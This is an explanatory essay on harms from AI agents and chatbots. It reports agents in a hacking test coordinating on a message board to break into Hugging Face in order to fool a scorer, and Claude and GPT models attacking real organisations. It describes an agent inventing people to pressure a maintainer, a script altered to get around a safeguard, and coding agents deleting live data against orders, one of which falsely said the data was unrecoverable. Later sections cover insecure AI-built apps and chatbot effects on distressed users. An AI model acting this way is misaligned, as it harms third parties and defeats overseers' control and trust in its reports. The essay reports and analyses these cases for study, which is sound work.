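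In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must turn a known flaw in a piece of software into a working attack, and it proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment intended to keep agents off the internet and apart from one another. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

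Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from this group. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for other ways to pass, and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software.

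OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of the machines or processes that handle the company's datasets and downloaded four private collections of code. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with safeguards on.

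### Why the agents attacked

Neither OpenAI nor METR found that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Both say the agents were trying to pass a test, but they describe the motives somewhat differently. OpenAI stresses that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classed about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. Most showed both interests, with 97 showing some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions.

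The agents could have passed without attacking anyone, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't use this method because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. About 700 agents attacked a company largely to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

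METR read the agents' written reasoning and found that they often noted that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. This contradicts Fortune's (2026) earlier report, in July, that the AI didn't know it was hacking. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Exceptions included an agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another that vetoed a plan to email a real person. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

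Nobody at OpenAI wanted this attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A defender of the claim could reply that the AI itself was malicious, but the claim is about the people who use AI.

METR's counts are more reliable than its findings about motives. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, which may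 have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

In its coverage of the summer's incidents, the law firm Pinsent Masons mentions that some people suspected a publicity stunt. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with the order of events, because Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible.

### Signs of trouble before July

Similar behaviour had also appeared during training in ordinary office tasks, where nobody had told the agents to hack. In May, OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files online. The agent couldn't open the files because it had no internet access, so it tried to break through the block. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and used them to change the time.

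Training had made such behaviour more common. A model in training receives a reward when it completes a task, and OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards by cheating or by using parts of the system they weren't meant to touch. Those rewards made them more likely to do so again. OpenAI tries to fix faulty tasks, but says the scale of training makes it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution.

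OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents that were using the software service as a message board. Staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. A week later, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. It fixed the flaw they had used and resumed testing on 7 July, but the next day agents found another way out. Even specialists with weeks of warning failed to recognise how serious the danger was.

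### Anthropic and AISI find similar cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs, about one in 23,500. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. One of the fictional targets also shared its name with a real company's website.

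The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on, taking login details and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed and ran. It considered that this might be the real internet but convinced itself that it was not, partly because the systems' date was 2026. A newer research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That seems fair for the mistake about internet access, but less fair for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising the mistake.

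The UK's AISI found its own case on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort and some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

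In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's real maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and hadn't told them what they must not do with it. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also behaved this way in runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

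AISI has since tested for this behaviour in a full simulation, where the software maintainers weren't real people. The test looked at supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, carried out such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

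A test by OpenAI suggests that AI can be dangerous even without a skilled or malicious user. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks like those its staff give to agents and counted serious departures from what the user had authorised. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about one task in 1,600 and one in 740. In one case, Astra extracted a login credential and used it to read workplace messages. In another, it changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system.

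Both results could be right, because AISI set a hard hacking problem with the safeguards off, while OpenAI simulated everyday programming. Astra is also a much better hacker. A model can behave better and still do more damage if its ability rises faster. For example, a model that attempts forbidden attacks half as often as its predecessor, but whose attempts are ten times as likely to succeed, will complete five times as many.

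### What these tests say about the claim

All these agents were working for skilled organisations that were trying to make AI safer, so these cases are direct evidence against the strong form of the claim. They don't refute the weak form, because the people who set up the tests were skilled, unlike the app-maker in the table of users.

The tests also can't show how often an ordinary user's agent will attack somebody, because the testers had removed safeguards, allowed very long runs and, sometimes by accident, set tasks with no permitted solution. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and harness from its public products. But if people used the public products a hundred times as much, a hundredfold drop would leave the number of incidents unchanged. According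 to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents at all the major AI companies, but these don't give a rate either.

### Coding agents that destroy data

Ordinary users have also had accidents, mostly with agents that write software. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then reported that the data couldn't be restored, but he managed to restore it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate users' development databases from their live ones.

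In late 2025 a Greek photographer asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to help him make a small program for sorting pictures. While clearing temporary files, the tool deleted everything on a drive. He had copies of most of the files elsewhere. He was not a professional programmer and was not trying to harm anyone.

Trained people have such accidents too. In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, an experienced engineer who runs online courses, used Claude Code to move a website to a new host. The record of what was already running was on his old computer, and in the resulting confusion the agent deleted the live system, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the system, found a surviving copy and restored it about a day later. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too heavily on the agent.

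These cases became public because the victims wrote about them. Nobody knows how many similar accidents go unreported or how many millions of tasks agents finish safely, so the cases can't be used to estimate how likely an accident is. They do show that an agent can seriously damage a small business while doing a routine job.

They also suggest that skill mostly protects against accidents, even though it makes deliberate attacks more likely to succeed. Trained programmers learn to keep backups, work on a copy and give a tool only the access it needs. A beginner may do none of this, and may approve a dangerous command without understanding it. AI may therefore be more dangerous in unskilled hands for this kind of harm, although Grigorev's case shows that training doesn't always prevent it.

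Developers can reduce the risk for everyone. OpenAI says that in tests of realistic office work, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions, though this is the company's assessment of its own product. Providers can also make accidents less damaging without improving the model, as Replit did.

### Software that works but isn't secure

A coding agent can also build what its user asks for and still leave an opening for an attacker. Suppose someone asks for an app where members of a running club can store their addresses and medical notes. The owner logs in, sees the right information and concludes that the app works. But if the agent didn't limit who can read the database, honest members won't notice the flaw, because it shows only when someone tries to read other people's records.

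Such security holes are common. In 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked at Replit, checked 1,645 apps that people had built with Lovable, a service that makes software from plain descriptions. He found that 170 of them, about 10%, let outsiders read private data, including names, email addresses and financial details. Replit competes with Lovable and stood to gain from the finding, but Lovable's users could check it for themselves.

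A larger leak followed in early 2026. Matt Schlicht had launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and said he hadn't written a line of its code. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database, which contained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million of the keys that agents used to log in. Schlicht hadn't meant to expose anyone, and his team fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz's warning.

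Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, gave coding agents 200 realistic requests to add features to existing software. With the best combination of agent and model, 61% of the solutions worked but only 10.5% were also secure, so about five in six working solutions had a security flaw. The security company Veracode tested more than 100 models in 2025 and found security flaws in 45% of the results. Both studies used tasks where security mistakes were likely, so neither figure applies to AI-written code in general. Zhao and colleagues also chose features that human programmers had once built insecurely, so their study doesn't show that agents are worse than people.

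Two experiments compared people who had an AI coding assistant with people who did not. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Neil Perry and colleagues studied 47 people and found that those with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think their code was secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students a programming task and found that those with an assistant produced serious security flaws at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others. Both experiments used assistants that are now several generations old.

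Comparing AI's code with a professional's is only partly relevant for ordinary users, because without AI, someone who can't program would have published no app or used a ready-made service with a security team. If an agent makes mistakes as often as a professional does but lets ten times as many people publish software, the number of insecure apps will still rise about tenfold.

A malicious attacker still has to use the opening, but that attacker need not have used AI, and the person who did use it meant well. The cybercrime researchers' warning about poorly secured AI systems concerned this combination. Attackers can now leave the searching to agents, so even an insecure app with 50 users may be worth finding.

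### Chatbot users in distress

Most people use AI by talking to it, sometimes when they are lonely or ill. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* what share of ChatGPT users showed signs of a crisis in a given week. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.15%, possibly including some of the same people, showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

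With a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people. That number is alarming, but it doesn't show that the chatbot caused any of their crises. Suppose 1% of all people go through a suicidal crisis each year, and each crisis lasts six weeks. In any one week, about 0.12% of people would be in crisis, or 1.2 million out of a billion, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The rate among users could match that of the wider population simply because users are part of it.

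Measurement error also matters when the thing being measured is so rare. A detection system that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce a million false alarms among a billion users. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change its estimates significantly.

To show causation, researchers need to know what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot, or with a different one. Some might have been better off, and others might have had nobody to talk to. If chatbots made matters worse for 1% of the 1.5 million, that would be 15,000 people a week, but the estimates don't indicate whether the true share is zero, 1% or 20%. They do show how many vulnerable people a badly designed chatbot could reach.

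*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, came closer to testing cause and effect. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks through text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. By the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it, and less sociable.

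This widely quoted result is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a short daily minimum. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one for a month is better or worse than not using one. The differences between the types of conversation are better evidence of cause and effect, but they were small and mixed. For example, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than open-ended ones did.

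Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found clearer evidence of an effect in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Sycophantic chatbots flatter their users and agree with them too readily. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. The answers were assigned at random, so the flattery probably caused the difference. Participants also rated the flattering answers more highly, which gives companies a reason to keep them. However, an unrepaired quarrel is a much smaller harm than a psychotic episode, and the experiments provide little evidence about people who are seriously ill.

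Most evidence about the gravest harms comes from individual cases. Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and reported in 2026 that 38 had used chatbots in ways that may have harmed their mental health, for example by reinforcing delusions. Doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the search probably missed many cases, and the records can't show that a chatbot caused the harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility.

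Most people in these studies and records were ordinary users, and harm did not require an attacker. If chatbots cause even a small part of the distress that OpenAI counted, the weak form of the claim is false for this kind of harm. The flattery experiments make some effect likely, but nobody has measured how large it is among people in crisis.

### Many small harms and a single large one

No known accident with a coding agent has come close to the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Lemkin, the photographer and Grigorev recovered all or most of their data, and leaking apps have mainly exposed the people who used them. These cases are evidence of widespread moderate harm, but we can learn very little from them about the chance of a catastrophe.

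It is harder to say whether harm to chatbot users could amount to a catastrophe. Among a billion users, there could in principle be thousands of grave injuries without any single event that would make the news. But these injuries would build up gradually, which gives companies time to notice and respond. In the same October 2025 announcement, OpenAI said that an update had reduced unsatisfactory answers in these sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. In a catastrophe in the usual sense, there is no time for an update, because a great deal goes wrong at once or the damage can't be undone.

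Independent accidents seldom happen all at once. If a thousand people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a database this year, about one of them will, and it is practically impossible that all of them will. This reasoning fails when AI agents influence one another or share faults. METR identified 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of one model, and they read the same messages and came to much the same conclusion.

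The Hugging Face intrusion is therefore more relevant to catastrophe than any of the accidents with ordinary users, even though the known damage was limited. It shows that a large number of agents can attack a target together without anyone ordering them to. AISI's tests suggest that agents may also deceive real people in the process. To cause a catastrophe, agents would have to do far more damage and keep going after people tried to stop them. Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out within about two days of the first break-in. No documented case shows an ordinary user's agent doing anything on that scale.

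Ordinary carelessness can contribute to a larger attack. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found working login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Other agents used exposed credentials like these to get into Hugging Face.
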